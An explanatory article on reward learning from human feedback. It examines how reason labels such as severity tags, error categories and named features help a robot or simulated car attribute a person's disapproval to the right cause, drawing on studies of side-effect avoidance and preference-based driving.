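# Human feedback that labels the reason for disapproval

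## What a bare disapproval leaves open

In machine learning, human feedback is a person's judgement of what a machine did, in a form that a training algorithm can use. Developers of language models collect it as a thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, or as a choice between two answers. Robotics researchers often show a person an action and ask whether they approve or disapprove. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and sorts such feedback along nine dimensions. A thumbs down is binary and applies to an instance, meaning one whole action or answer. Other feedback applies to a feature, meaning a measurable property of the action or answer, such as its speed or its distance from a vase.

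A person who marks a robot's route as bad usually has a specific objection, but the mark alone, called a disapproval label, doesn't include it. A reason label is any information the person adds about why the route was bad. Attribution means working out which property of the route caused the disapproval. Without a reason label, the learning algorithm has to infer that property.

### How an agent learns from approval

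The learner in this research is an agent that moves between states by taking actions. For a robot pushing a box across a room, the state might include the robot's position, whether it is pushing the box, and the kind of floor it is on. An action might be a step in one direction. A task reward assigns a number to each action in each state, such as minus one for each unit of time spent. The agent then computes a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible.

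When developers can't write a formula for the task reward, as with summarizing news articles, they train a reward model on people's judgements to score actions or outputs. If the judgements are choices between two options A and B, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the probability that a person prefers A at e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)), where r is the score. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made more likely. The formula uses only each option's total score, so a choice doesn't directly constrain which property produced that score.

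In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) define a negative side effect as an undesired effect of an agent's actions that occurs in addition to the intended effects and is missing from the agent's model. Their recurring example is a robot that must push a box from one place to another as fast as possible. Its model includes everything that affects time but nothing about rugs, so it pushes the box over the rug and dirties the rug. They consider only harm that is unwelcome but not catastrophic and that does not stop the robot from finishing the job.

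Their remedy leaves the task reward alone and adds a learned penalty function for side effects. The robot picks actions at random and asks a person about each. An approved action gets a penalty of zero, and a disapproved one gets a fixed penalty k, which they set to the largest penalty in the problem. A regression model extends these penalties to situations the robot has not asked about. The robot then plans again, still putting the task first, but it may give up a limited amount of task reward, called the slack, to do less damage.

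Using one k for every disapproval discards information about severity. In the box-pushing simulation, one kind of surface has a true penalty of 10 and another has a true penalty of 5. A strict approver rejects both, so both enter the training data as 10. A lenient approver rejects only the more severe one, so the other enters as zero. With 500 queries, strict approval still reduced the damage substantially when a clean path existed. It did worse when every path crossed some bad surface, because the robot had to choose the lesser harm and its training data did not distinguish the two.

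The scheme also treats every disapproval as a response to a side effect. If a person presses "bad" because the robot was slow, that press still puts a number into the penalty function.

### One disapproved route, two possible faults

Suppose a robot has tried several routes and a person has disapproved of exactly one. That route was slow, and it dirtied a rug; the approved routes did neither. The disapproval enters the data as a penalty of 10. Write s for the penalty on slowness and d for the penalty on dirtying the rug, and assume that penalties add up and never go below zero. All the robot has is

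s + d = 10.

The total penalty of 10 could come entirely from the rug, entirely from slowness, or from a split such as 3 for the rug and 7 for slowness. An algorithm that starts both penalties at zero and raises them in equal steps until they add up to 10 will stop at 5 and 5, which looks like a fair compromise.

The robot then has to choose between two new routes, a slow one that avoids the rug and a fast one that crosses it. If the person objected only to the rug, the true penalties are 0 for the slow route and 10 for the fast one, but the robot predicts 5 for each. Since the predicted penalties are equal, the choice depends on the task reward, which favours speed, so the robot drives over the rug. The 5 points for slowness are wrong both because the person didn't object to slowness and because the task reward already penalises it.

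If the person had named the rug as the whole reason, s would be 0 and d would be 10, and that one label would be enough for the robot to rank both new routes correctly.

The robot's problem is called partial identifiability. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of feedback as a constraint and call the set of reward functions that satisfy every constraint the feasible set. In the rug example, the feasible set is every pair of penalties that sums to 10. Feedback on another route that is both slow and dirty, or on a thousand such routes, repeats the same equation and removes nothing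 from the set.

Feedback on a different route would also help, without a reason label. If the person approves of a slow, clean route, it follows that s = 0 and d = 10. This is the main alternative to asking for reasons, but its usefulness depends on how often such routes turn up. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where no comparison separates size from colour. The person always prefers a large red box to a small blue one, so a reward model can fit the data perfectly using colour alone. Colour is then a coincidental cue, a feature that accompanies the good examples without being the reason for the judgement.

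Researchers disagree somewhat about how much ordinary data it takes to get rid of such a cue. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, argue that two perfectly correlated causes are impossible to separate and that separating strongly correlated ones takes a great deal of data. For example, complete answers are seldom short, so a preference for completeness is hard to tell from a preference for length. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, find that more data from the same source does not fix the problem. A model generally puts weight on a coincidental cue if the preferred answers have more of it on average, or if it correlates with the true cause, in which case some of the weight on one shifts to the other. Their proof covers a simplified class of models under a linear approximation, and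 it allows for exceptions where the two effects cancel. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume that the learner has every feature that matters to the judgement and that no hidden trait of the labeller distorts it. Both papers lead to much the same practical advice for someone with a fixed labelling budget and a strong correlation.

The damage can be large. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons, which they generated from a known true reward so that they could check the outcome. The reward models picked the better option in 93 to 98 per cent of held-out comparisons. But robots trained on them reached a target in only 10 per cent of attempts, fed a patient in 60 per cent and scratched an itch in 1 per cent, compared with 83, 99 and 97 per cent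 for robots trained on the true reward. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the examples. The reward model had learned to use the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance, so it scored a spoon behind the patient's head above a spoon in the mouth.

Developers can also create the missing comparisons. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) uses ties, which are pairs that differ only in the coincidental cue and count as equally good. For the robot, a tie would be two clean routes, one slow and one fast, between which the person has no preference. The method needs no stated reasons, and careful selection reduces the number of ties required. But developers build the pairs by making a known change to the cue and leaving everything else roughly the same, so someone must first suspect the right cue and therefore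 already have part of the reason.

### What a reason label can carry

The smallest addition to a bare disapproval is a severity label. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) compares plain approval with an annotated version in which the person also marks the severity or category of each disapproved action's side effect. For the single route above, a "severe" label confirms that the total is 10 but still doesn't determine the split. Labels on several routes can help determine it. Suppose the person dislikes slowness and dirt equally, at 5 each, and disapproves of both a slow, clean route and a slow, dirty one. Bare labels record 10 for each route. That gives s = 10 and s + d = 10, so d = 0 and the rug has no effect on the penalty. If the first route is labeled "mild" and the second "severe", the equations become s = 5 and s + d = 10, which give the correct value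 of 5 for both penalties.

An error category is an entry from a fixed list, such as "took too long" or "damaged something". Choosing the second attributes the disapproval to a side effect rather than to task performance, which is the distinction that matters most for the rug. It does not distinguish damage to the rug from a scratch the robot left on a table leg during the same trip. A fault also has a category only if whoever wrote the list thought of it.

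Naming a feature is more exact, because "the rug" picks out d and nothing else. But the robot must have some measurement that the word can refer to. Saisubramanian and colleagues ran their simulation again without surface type among the robot's features, so the robot could learn only from whether it was pushing the box. Pushing the box then received approval on bare floor and disapproval on the rug, with no feature to distinguish the two cases, and the robot learned less well. Telling that robot about the rug would not help until someone gave it a way to detect one.

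Free text can serve any of these purposes, or none. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) sorts what people say into evaluative, imperative and descriptive remarks before extracting features from it. "Terrible route" is evaluative, a disapproval label in words. "Go round by the door" is imperative; it points to a better action, but the learner still has to infer what was wrong with the first. "Boxes leave marks on rugs" is descriptive and names the feature. So a text box collects reasons only when people choose to write them, and the algorithm then has to interpret the words.

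Hwang and colleagues note that a judgement between two alternatives carries at most one bit of information. A label from a longer list can carry more, though how much depends on how labellers use the list.

### The only reason, the main reason or one of the reasons

Say the person does mention the rug. What follows about slowness depends on how completely the remark accounts for the disapproval.

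| The rug was | Penalty on the rug (d) | Penalty on slowness (s) | Which new route has the lower penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| not mentioned | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | unknown |
| the only reason | 10 | 0 | the slow, clean one, by 10 |
| the main reason | more than 5 | less than 5 | the slow, clean one, by an unknown margin |
| one of the reasons | more than 0 | less than 10 | unknown |

Lazzati and Metelli propose a cautious rule for such cases, which is to choose the answer with the smallest worst-case error over the feasible set. With no reason given, the cautious guess for the rug penalty is 5, and it can be wrong by up to 5. If the rug is labeled the main reason, the guess rises to 7.5 and the worst-case error halves to 2.5. If the rug is labeled only one of the reasons, that rules out the rug being irrelevant, but the guess and the worst-case error both stay at 5.

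An algorithm can also give the remark too much weight. Suppose the person minded slowness and the rug equally but mentioned only the rug. If the algorithm treated the rug as the only reason, it would set s to 0 and d to 10, each off by 5, whereas the even split from the bare label would have been exactly right.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) surveys psychological research on how people select a small subset of the causes they know of and offer it as the explanation. According to *Explainable AI* (2017), they usually give one or two causes and count on the listener to fill in the rest. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) adds that an informative explanation has to go beyond what the listener already believes. A person who knows that the robot's job is to be quick may therefore see no point in telling it that slow is bad, and will mention the rug because that is new information.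 Silence about slowness is thus weak evidence that slowness did not matter.

Some methods build into training an assumption about whether the stated reason is the only one or just the main one. Hwang and colleagues split each option's score into a part that corresponds to the stated reason and a remainder, and offer two variants. The first pushes the two options' remainders to be equal, which treats the stated reason as the only one. The second requires only that the stated reason account for more of the difference between the options than the remainder does, which treats it as the main one. They recommend the first where a few recurring reasons govern most judgements and the second where many reasons are plausible. Neither variant fits cases where a person has mentioned one of several reasons of similar weight.

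### Two questions for any reason label

The results of Tien and colleagues show why accuracy on more examples like those in training cannot establish whether attribution improved. A test of attribution has to include cases where the features occur separately, such as the slow, clean route and the fast, dirty one, and check whether the learner penalizes the right feature.

Giving a reason takes effort. Metz and colleagues list ease, meaning the time and mental effort that feedback demands, among seven qualities of good feedback. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2021), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, warn that collecting feedback generally takes a lot of resources, especially when it needs constant oversight or puts a heavy cognitive load on the user. A reason should be compared with the plain labels the user could have given with the same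 effort. If naming the rug takes as long as judging one more route, and the next route happens to be slow and clean, the plain label does just as well.

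## Tagging how severe a robot's side effect was

A severity label adds one word, such as "mild" or "severe", to a disapproval. In *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) trained simulated robots with and without this label. The label helped a lot when a simulated person corrected the robot's route, but made no difference when the person only approved or disapproved of single actions. Anand, Saisubramanian and three colleagues later tested their wider method with 30 people and a real robot arm, and published the results in the 2026 journal version of *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*.

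### From an answer to a penalty

In the vase task, the simplest of the simulations, a robot crosses a grid to reach a goal, with a penalty of 1 for each step. Breaking a vase on carpet is a mild side effect with a true penalty of 5, while breaking one on hard floor is severe and has a penalty of 10. In a second task, the robot pushes a box. Pushing it unwrapped is a mild side effect over wood and a severe one over carpet, but the robot can avoid any damage by taking one step to wrap the box.

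The robot can ask for feedback in several formats. In the approval format, described earlier, it asks about random actions and the person answers yes or no. Annotated approval adds the severity of every action the person rejects. In the corrections format, the person watches the robot follow its usual route and steps in at a bad action to show it an acceptable one. The robot then assumes that every other action in that situation is bad. Annotated corrections add the severity of the side effect that made the person step in. In the demonstration format, the person shows a safe action, and the robot marks its own planned action as bad if the two differ.

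Whatever the format, the program labels each answer "no side effect", "mild" or "severe". An approved action gets "no side effect", and an annotated one gets the severity the person gave. A disapproval with no severity gets "severe".

Next, a classifier learns to predict the label from a few features. In the vase task these are whether there is a vase and whether there is carpet. Anand and Saisubramanian use a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote. The program then turns each predicted label into a penalty of 0, 5 or 10. (The 2024 workshop paper gives 1 instead of 0 for a harmless action; later versions give 0.)

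The robot plans its route to minimise steps plus penalties, weighted equally, whereas the earlier method of Saisubramanian and colleagues put the task first. One penalty point now counts as much as one step, so a penalty twice as large as it should be can make the robot take a long detour.

### A seven-step detour

Suppose a robot's direct route bumps a cardboard box, a mild side effect with a true penalty of 5. A detour around the box adds 7 steps, each with a penalty of 1. (This example leaves out slips, though one move in five goes wrong in the simulations.) If the person disapproves of the bump without saying how severe it is, the program stores it as "severe", with a penalty of 10, and the robot takes the detour because 7 is less than 10. If the person had said "mild", the program would have stored a penalty of 5 and the robot would have gone straight through. Leaving out the severity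 therefore raises the robot's true penalty from 5 to 7.

The label matters here only because the detour's 7 steps fall between 5 and 10. Under either label, the robot would take a 3-step detour and refuse a 12-step one.

The loss can be larger when the robot has to hit something. Suppose one route goes through the cardboard box and another goes through a glass bowl with a true penalty of 10. The bowl route is one step shorter. After two bare disapprovals, the robot assigns both obstacles a penalty of 10, so it takes the shorter route and breaks the bowl. This adds 10 to its total penalty, whereas hitting the box and taking the extra step would have added 6.

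Something similar happened in the 2024 simulations with a rival method, which chooses a feedback format by estimating how reliably the person answers in it. In a version of the vase task where the robot could not avoid every vase, a robot that had learned nothing caused an average of 6.78 mild breakages and 4.83 severe ones. With the rival method, mild breakages fell to 0.82, but severe ones averaged 5.14. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* attributes the rival method's additional side effects, especially the unavoidable ones, to a reward function that does not fully capture the two penalties.

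### How the robot chooses what to ask

In the wider method, adaptive feedback selection, the robot decides which situations to ask about and what format to use. It groups situations by their features, asks about some from every group, and then asks more about the groups where recent answers contradicted the classifier.

To measure the contradiction, it compares two distributions of labels. Take a situation with four possible actions, all of which the classifier considers harmless. The prediction is 100 per cent "no side effect". If the person then disapproves of one action, the collected labels become 75 per cent "no side effect" and 25 per cent "severe". The gap between the two is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over labels of p × log(p/q), where p is a label's share in the answers and q its share in the predictions. (In this example it is strictly infinite, because the classifier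 gave "severe" no chance at all, so a working program has to put a small number in place of the zero.)

For the format, *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* gives this score, and the robot asks in whichever format scores highest:

score(f) = ψ(f) / (V(f) × C(f)) + √(log t / (n(f) + ε))

ψ(f) is the chance that the person answers in format f, and C(f) is the time or mental effort an answer takes. V(f) is the average divergence between the labels collected so far and the classifier's predictions after it has trained on them. The second term steers the robot back towards formats it has rarely used. In that term, t is the current round number, n(f) is how many times the person has answered in that format, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

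The researchers use "informative" rather narrowly, to describe a format with a small V. V is small when the classifier reproduces the labels it received, whether or not those labels are right. If every mild side effect is labeled "severe", a classifier that learns to predict "severe" shows no divergence, and the format scores well. The rule therefore does not directly reward a format for separating mild side effects from severe ones.

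When Anand and Saisubramanian gave all formats the same cost and the same chance of an answer, the robot mostly chose approval and annotated approval. They explain that approval can concern any action in any situation, but a correction can concern only the route the robot is following. Yet both approval formats did badly when the researchers tested each format alone.

### Severity labels in the 2024 simulations

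The table gives results for three tasks. Each cell shows the percentage of actions that the classifier labelled correctly, followed in brackets by its F1 scores for "no side effect", "mild" and "severe", in that order. An F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a category's cases that the classifier finds with the share of its labels for that category that are correct.

| Format | Vase, avoidable | Vase, unavoidable | Box-pushing, avoidable |
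|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 73.90 (0.84, 0, 0.40) | 69.07 (0.80, 0, 0.40) | 61.57 (0.76, 0, 0) |
| Annotated approval | 73.90 (0.84, 0, 0.40) | 69.07 (0.80, 0, 0.40) | 61.57 (0.76, 0, 0) |
| Corrections | 83.00 (1.00, 0, 0.60) | 76.56 (0.97, 0, 0.50) | 70.46 (0.94, 0, 0.42) |
| Annotated corrections | 100 (1.00, 1.00, 1.00) | 96.26 (0.97, 1.00, 0.86) | 92.30 (0.94, 0.89, 0.89) |
| Demonstration | 70.83 (0.82, 0, 0) | 65.33 (0.79, 0, 0) | 61.57 (0.76, 0, 0) |
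| Adaptive selection | 95.67 (1.00, 0.85, 0.82) | 91.33 (0.97, 0.86, 0.72) | 83.71 (0.88, 0.87, 0) |

Severity labels raised the accuracy of corrections by 17 points in the first task, 20 in the second and 22 in the third. Approval was unchanged to two decimal places in all three.

These averages come from only three test layouts per task. For bare corrections in the first task, Anand and Saisubramanian report a standard error of 0.08 beside the 83.00. The 0.08 is most likely a fraction, meaning 8 percentage points.

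Part of the gain from adding a severity label to corrections follows from the design. Bare corrections cannot produce the label "mild", so their F1 score for "mild" would be zero after any number of questions. In the avoidable vase task, the classifier trained on bare corrections made no mistakes, to two decimal places, about which actions were harmless, so its only remaining errors were mild side effects that it called severe. Adding the severity label fixed those errors.

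Approval failed at an earlier stage, since a robot must recognise side effects before it can tell mild ones from severe ones. In box-pushing, the scores for approval, annotated approval and demonstration match those of a classifier that always answers "no side effect". If 61.57 per cent of the test actions were harmless, that classifier would be right 61.57 per cent of the time, and its F1 score for harmless actions would be 2 × 0.6157 / 1.6157, or 0.76.

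The researchers' explanation is that both approval formats need more samples to learn where side effects occur. This is plausible because in these formats the human judges random actions, many of which are harmless. A correction is given where the robot went wrong, and it also marks all the other actions there as bad. Consistent with this, the researchers found that approval improved considerably when combined with corrections, but approval combined with annotated approval still needed far more samples to learn the severities.

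That doesn't explain everything, though. If 62 per cent of the box-pushing test actions were harmless, about 38 per cent of random questions about a similar mix of actions should involve side effects. The vase task also has only three combinations of features to learn: no vase, a vase on carpet and a vase on hard floor. A handful of answers that call a broken vase on carpet "mild" should be enough to teach that category. Yet the classifier trained on annotated approval never identified a mild side effect correctly, although it identified some severe ones. More samples might fix this, but the table gives only one result per format and none for larger samples.

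Better labels also don't necessarily reduce damage. In box-pushing, adaptive selection scored zero at identifying severe side effects, but the robot it trained caused no side effects of either kind in the reported trials. A robot that did no learning averaged 14.40 mild and 5.11 severe ones. This is probably because wrapping the box takes one step and prevents both kinds, so a robot that expects even mild damage will wrap it. Anand and Saisubramanian also found that corrections alone reduced damage with relatively few answers in every task where they tried them. However, corrections require someone to watch the robot all the time, with or without severity labels.

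A fourth task used the arcade game *Freeway*, in which a chicken crosses a road full of cars. Every collision counts as severe, so there was no severity label to test. Accuracy was a poor measure in this task because the data held about 300,000 harmless situations and only about 4,000 severe ones. Feedback from a player's gaze direction reached 98.68 per cent accuracy but had an F1 score of zero for collisions. Demonstration reached 77.69 per cent and adaptive selection 71.98 per cent, each with an F1 score of 0.03 for collisions.

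The 2026 journal version of *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* adds a simulated drive through city streets, where crossing grass is mild, crossing grass with puddles is severe, and the robot cannot avoid both. A robot that ignored side effects had an average cost of 36.11, one with perfect knowledge of the penalties had 51.37, and one using adaptive selection had 64.8. Some of the extra travel under adaptive selection may have been detours around mild damage that the program had stored as severe, but the averages do not separate these detours from other mistakes.

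### Thirty people and a robot arm

In the 2026 study, a robot arm carried a plush toy and a rigid box to two bins, past obstacles that were fragile or sturdy. Hitting a fragile obstacle was a severe side effect with the box and a mild one with the toy, while hitting a sturdy obstacle was mild with the box and harmless with the toy.

The participants, aged 18 to 72, taught the robot in four formats. They approved or disapproved of a simulated action, picked the safer of two simulated actions, corrected the arm by hand, or demonstrated a safe position by guiding the arm there by hand. Each person went through four conditions in an order that varied between people. In the full method, the robot chose the situations and the formats. A second condition used randomly chosen situations, a third used only demonstrations, and the fourth used the rival method that estimates how reliably people answer.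 After each condition, the participants rated their workload from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high).

| Condition | Average penalty (standard error) | Workload (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Full adaptive selection | 3.83 (1.21) | 2.34 (0.12) |
| Rival method | 5.00 (0.00) | 2.64 (0.19) |
| Demonstrations only | 10.50 (0.37) | 2.56 (0.19) |
| Situations chosen at random | 11.55 (1.57) | 2.26 (0.15) |

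The full method did much less damage than its two reduced versions. Its lead over the rival method was 1.17, slightly less than the standard error of that difference, and the article reports no significance test for the penalties. In the tests of workload ratings, the only significant difference was that choosing situations at random felt easier than the rival method. The full method's workload rating was also lower than the rival's, but not significantly.

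None of the four formats included a severity label, so the study didn't measure what one adds. If anything, it shows how well a robot can do without one. Every objection from a participant was recorded as "severe", including objections to nudging a sturdy obstacle with the box, and the full method still brought the average penalty below that of a single mild collision. This result is encouraging for adaptive selection but only weakly supports asking people about severity.

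### The assumed price of a severity label

In the 2024 simulations, Anand and Saisubramanian set the cost of approval at 9 and of annotated approval at 7, and the cost of corrections at 8 and of annotated corrections at 6. They give no reason for assigning lower costs to the annotated formats. One would expect annotation to take at least as much effort, because a person who gives a severity has already done everything that a bare disapproval requires.

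The accuracy gap for corrections does not depend on these numbers, because bare corrections can never produce the label "mild". The numbers do affect how often the robot asks for severity under adaptive selection, and how much information it gets from a given budget. A budget of 400 covers 50 rounds of bare corrections or 66 rounds of annotated ones.

The selection rule is also sensitive to the assumption. The simulated person answers 70 per cent of requests for a correction and 65 per cent of requests for an annotated one. If the two formats have equal divergence and the robot has used them equally often, it prefers the annotated one when 0.65 / C is greater than 0.70 / 8, where C is the cost of an annotated correction. This is true for costs below about 7.4, so the robot chooses annotated corrections at the assumed cost of 6. If they cost as much as bare corrections, they would need a lower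 divergence to be chosen.

By the same calculation, annotated approval stays ahead up to a higher cost, 10.8, because the simulation assumes that people answer it 60 per cent of the time and bare approval only 50 per cent of the time. The assumption that people are more willing to answer when the robot asks for more is also not based on any measurement.

The human study did measure effort for the bare formats, and the ratings contradict the simulated costs. Approval was the most expensive format in the simulation, at 9, and demonstration was the cheapest, at 5. The 30 participants rated approval the least work, at 2.11, and demonstration the most, at 2.62. This was the only significant difference between any two formats. Real people might also find severity labels easier or harder than expected, but nobody in the study had to give one. (Researchers have measured labelling times for error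 categories, though in translation review and not in robotics.)

### Accurate answers and a known task

Both works assume that a person's answers are accurate. This matters more for severity labels than for bare disapproval. When a person rightly objects to a side effect without giving its severity, the program stores the maximum penalty, whereas a mistaken severity label can make the stored penalty too small. Suppose the 7-step detour leads around a glass bowl with a true penalty of 10, and the person calls the collision "mild" by mistake or because they don't care much for the bowl. The robot then goes straight through the bowl, causing 10 points of damage to save 7 steps. Several correct answers about similar bowls would probably outweigh one mistaken label in the classifier. But the errors would not be outweighed if the person consistently underrated the damage, and the 2026 article names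 biased feedback as an open problem.

The researchers also chose the features well. In the vase task, the classifier is told whether there is a vase and whether there is carpet, and those two facts fully determine the severity. It doesn't have to learn that carpet matters and that, for example, the vase's colour doesn't. If the robot had fifty features, a label of "mild" would be much harder to use.

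The largest gap concerns complaints about poor task performance, which the experiments didn't include. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* assumes that the robot's model already contains everything it needs for the task, including the penalty for each step. The simulated person objected only to side effects, and the human participants judged whether actions were safe, so the robot never had to work out whether a complaint was about damage or delay. Severity labels wouldn't have resolved this. If someone watched the robot take its 7-step detour across bare floor and labeled that "mild" because it wasted time, the program would store a side-effect penalty of 5 for moving across bare floor.

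## Asking which feature decided between two ways of driving

People can attribute a complaint to delay rather than damage only if both are offered as answers. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) showed people pairs of simulated drives and asked which drive they preferred and which feature was most responsible for the preference. The list of features covered both kinds of reason, including the car's speed and its distance from other cars. People usually preferred a car trained on 20 comparisons with this added question to one trained on 20 comparisons alone.

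The idea of a robot asking about features is older. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, showed 12 people videos of simple manual tasks and let them ask questions before trying the tasks themselves. About 82 per cent of the questions concerned features, such as whether the way of gripping a block mattered. (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, use "feature query" for something else, a request to set a few weights directly.)

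### A model of both answers

The car's reward is a weighted sum of seven features:

r = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ₇φ₇

Each φ is a measurement, such as speed or closeness to the edge of the road. Each θ is a weight for how much the person likes that feature, and it is negative if they dislike it. The program doesn't know the weights, so it keeps a probability for every candidate set of them. After an answer a to a question q, it applies Bayes' rule:

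new probability of θ ∝ old probability of θ × P(a | θ, q)

Candidates that made the answer likely gain probability, and the others lose it.

This requires a model of how people answer. For the choice between drives A and B, Basu and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry formula again, but multiply each drive's total reward by a rationality coefficient, β_c. If β_c is zero, people choose at random. The higher it is, the more reliably they choose the drive with the higher reward.

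For the second answer, each feature has a contribution, which is its weight times the difference between the two drives on that feature, written ΔΦ. People are most likely to name the feature with the largest contribution, whether positive or negative:

P(f) = e^(β_f |θ_f ΔΦ_f|) / Σᵢ e^(β_f |θᵢ ΔΦᵢ|)

Suppose drive A is faster than drive B and also leaves more room around other cars. For this person the speed contributes 3 and the extra room contributes 2. With β_f at 2.5, the chance that they name speed is e^7.5 / (e^7.5 + e^5), or about 92 per cent. (The other five features, on which the drives are equal, hardly change this.)

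Now suppose the program also has a second candidate set of weights, under which speed contributes 2 and room contributes 3. Both sets give A the same lead of 5 points, so if the program started with even odds between them, the odds are still even after the person chooses A. When the person then names speed, the odds move to about 92 to 8 in favour of the first set. The program treats the unnamed features as having probably contributed less, but not as irrelevant.

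The second answer is most useful when several features favour the same drive, as in this example. If A were instead faster but passed other cars more closely, and the person was known to like speed and dislike tight gaps, choosing A would already show that speed outweighed closeness.

The paper's printed formula for the feature answer differs slightly from the one above. It takes the absolute value of the difference between the drives but keeps the sign of the weight, so people would be very unlikely to name a feature they dislike. Suppose a driver hates being near the edge of the road, so that the edge contributes −3 and speed contributes 2. Under the printed formula, this driver would name the edge about 4 times in a million, even though it mattered most. When Basu and colleagues fit β_f to people's answers, they use a formula that takes the absolute value of the whole contribution, which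 is presumably what they meant throughout.

Even the corrected version can predict that a person will name a feature that counted against the drive they chose. Suppose three features contribute −3, 2 and 2, so the person prefers A by 1 point. The model gives an 86 per cent chance that they will name the first feature, but someone who has just picked A would more likely name something good about it. Basu and colleagues treat the choice and the named feature as independent given the weights, so that someone who picks a drive by mistake can still give a useful reason. They mention the alternative of allowing only features that agree with the choice, but they don't test it.

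### Simulated drivers and a pilot with real ones

Basu and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people with 20 different sets of true weights, asking up to 40 questions. For each question, the program picked from a pool of about 7,000 pairs of drives. Every drive in the pool was the best possible under some plausible reward function.

With simulated people who never made mistakes, the feature answers improved all four measures of accuracy. The largest effect was on the probability the program assigned to the true weights. The smallest effect, which was still statistically significant, was on how close the program's best estimate was to those weights. This suggests that the feature answers mostly increased the program's confidence in weights it would have estimated fairly well anyway. They also reduced regret, the reward lost when the car drove in new settings with the learned weights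 instead of the true ones.

The researchers ran a small pilot to measure how often real people make mistakes. They estimated β_c at 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons that came with a feature question. At those values, if one drive is better by half a point, a person would pick it 69 per cent of the time in a plain comparison and 94 per cent of the time with a feature question.

One explanation is that having to name a feature makes people look more carefully. Most users in the pilot thought so, and gave an average rating of 6.0 out of 7 to a statement that the feature questions improved their comparisons. But the program also chose different pairs for the two methods. When it was going to ask for a feature, it favoured pairs that differed in very few features, because the answer would then be more useful. Such pairs are probably easier to compare even without the feature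 question. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need to have people judge the same pairs with and without that question.

The simulations with imperfect people have the same confound. According to the paper's text, they used the pilot's estimates, so the simulated people who named features were also better at comparing drives. (A caption lists similar values the other way round.) The feature answers again improved all four measures, but the simulations with perfect answers are clearer evidence that the reasons themselves helped.

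When simulated people named features at random, the program still did about as well as it did with comparisons alone, and it improved steadily as the answers became more accurate. The program assumed a β_f of 2.5. Using the pilot estimate of 3.8 instead would raise the 92 per cent in the earlier example to 98.

### "I don't know" as an answer

Sometimes no single feature decides a person's choice. Basu and colleagues therefore let simulated people skip the feature question, and the program then used only the comparison. A simulated person skipped the question when all seven features had a similar chance of being the answer, between about 8 and 21 per cent each.

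Skipping raised the probability of the true weights from 0.012 to 0.016, averaged over 100 runs of 40 questions for one set of true weights. It also raised the total probability of all similar weights from 0.6 to 0.8, though the paper elsewhere gives the 0.8 as 0.9. This makes sense, because a forced answer from someone with no clear reason is mostly noise.

The researchers then gave the program an accurate model of when people would skip, so that it could avoid wasting feature questions. The two probabilities fell to 0.003 and 0.23, about as bad as never asking for features, although the researchers had expected a further gain.

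They suspect the rule that chose the questions. It picked the question whose answer was expected to remove the most "volume", meaning the most probability taken from the candidate weights before the program rescaled the probabilities to add up to one. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) later proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that this rule is seriously flawed because it gives a pair of identical options the highest possible score.

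Two questions illustrate their argument. In the first, the drives are identical, so everyone answers at random. In the second, half of the candidate weights mean the person would certainly choose A, and the other half mean they would certainly choose B. Each answer has a probability of one half in both cases, so the volume rule scores both questions at 0.5. But only the second question is informative, because its answer eliminates half the candidates. Bıyık and colleagues recommend scoring questions by information gain, which is the program's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty. The first question then scores 1 − 1 = 0 bits and the second scores 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

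This flaw could have caused the harm from modelling "I don't know", though neither paper tests this. A skipped question has two possible answers, A or B, and can score at most 0.5. An answered one has 14 (two drives times seven features) and can score up to 0.93. The rule may therefore have steered the program towards questions that people were barely willing to answer, where their reasons were still close to random. If so, the remedy is a better selection rule, and "I don't know" is still worth offering.

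### Ten people and two learned cars

In the main study, 10 students with at least a year of driving experience answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 that also asked which feature decided their choice. They could skip the feature part. For each person, the program learned one set of weights from the plain comparisons and another from the questions with the feature part. Each person then compared the two resulting cars in 10 new settings, and overall they chose the car trained with feature answers 74 per cent of the time.

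They also rated it higher on whether it drove as they wanted and whether they would like to ride in it. The difference was also significant for whether the car had the right combination of safety and efficiency, the rating closest to the distinction between task performance and side effects. However, the study didn't check the individual weights, so a car could have been rated higher because it got speed right, kept its distance, or did better on some other feature.

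The 74 per cent figure is encouraging, but it comes from only 10 people, and each person's 10 choices all depended on the same two sets of weights. The car trained with feature answers also benefited from more consistent comparisons and from pairs that were probably easier to judge, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

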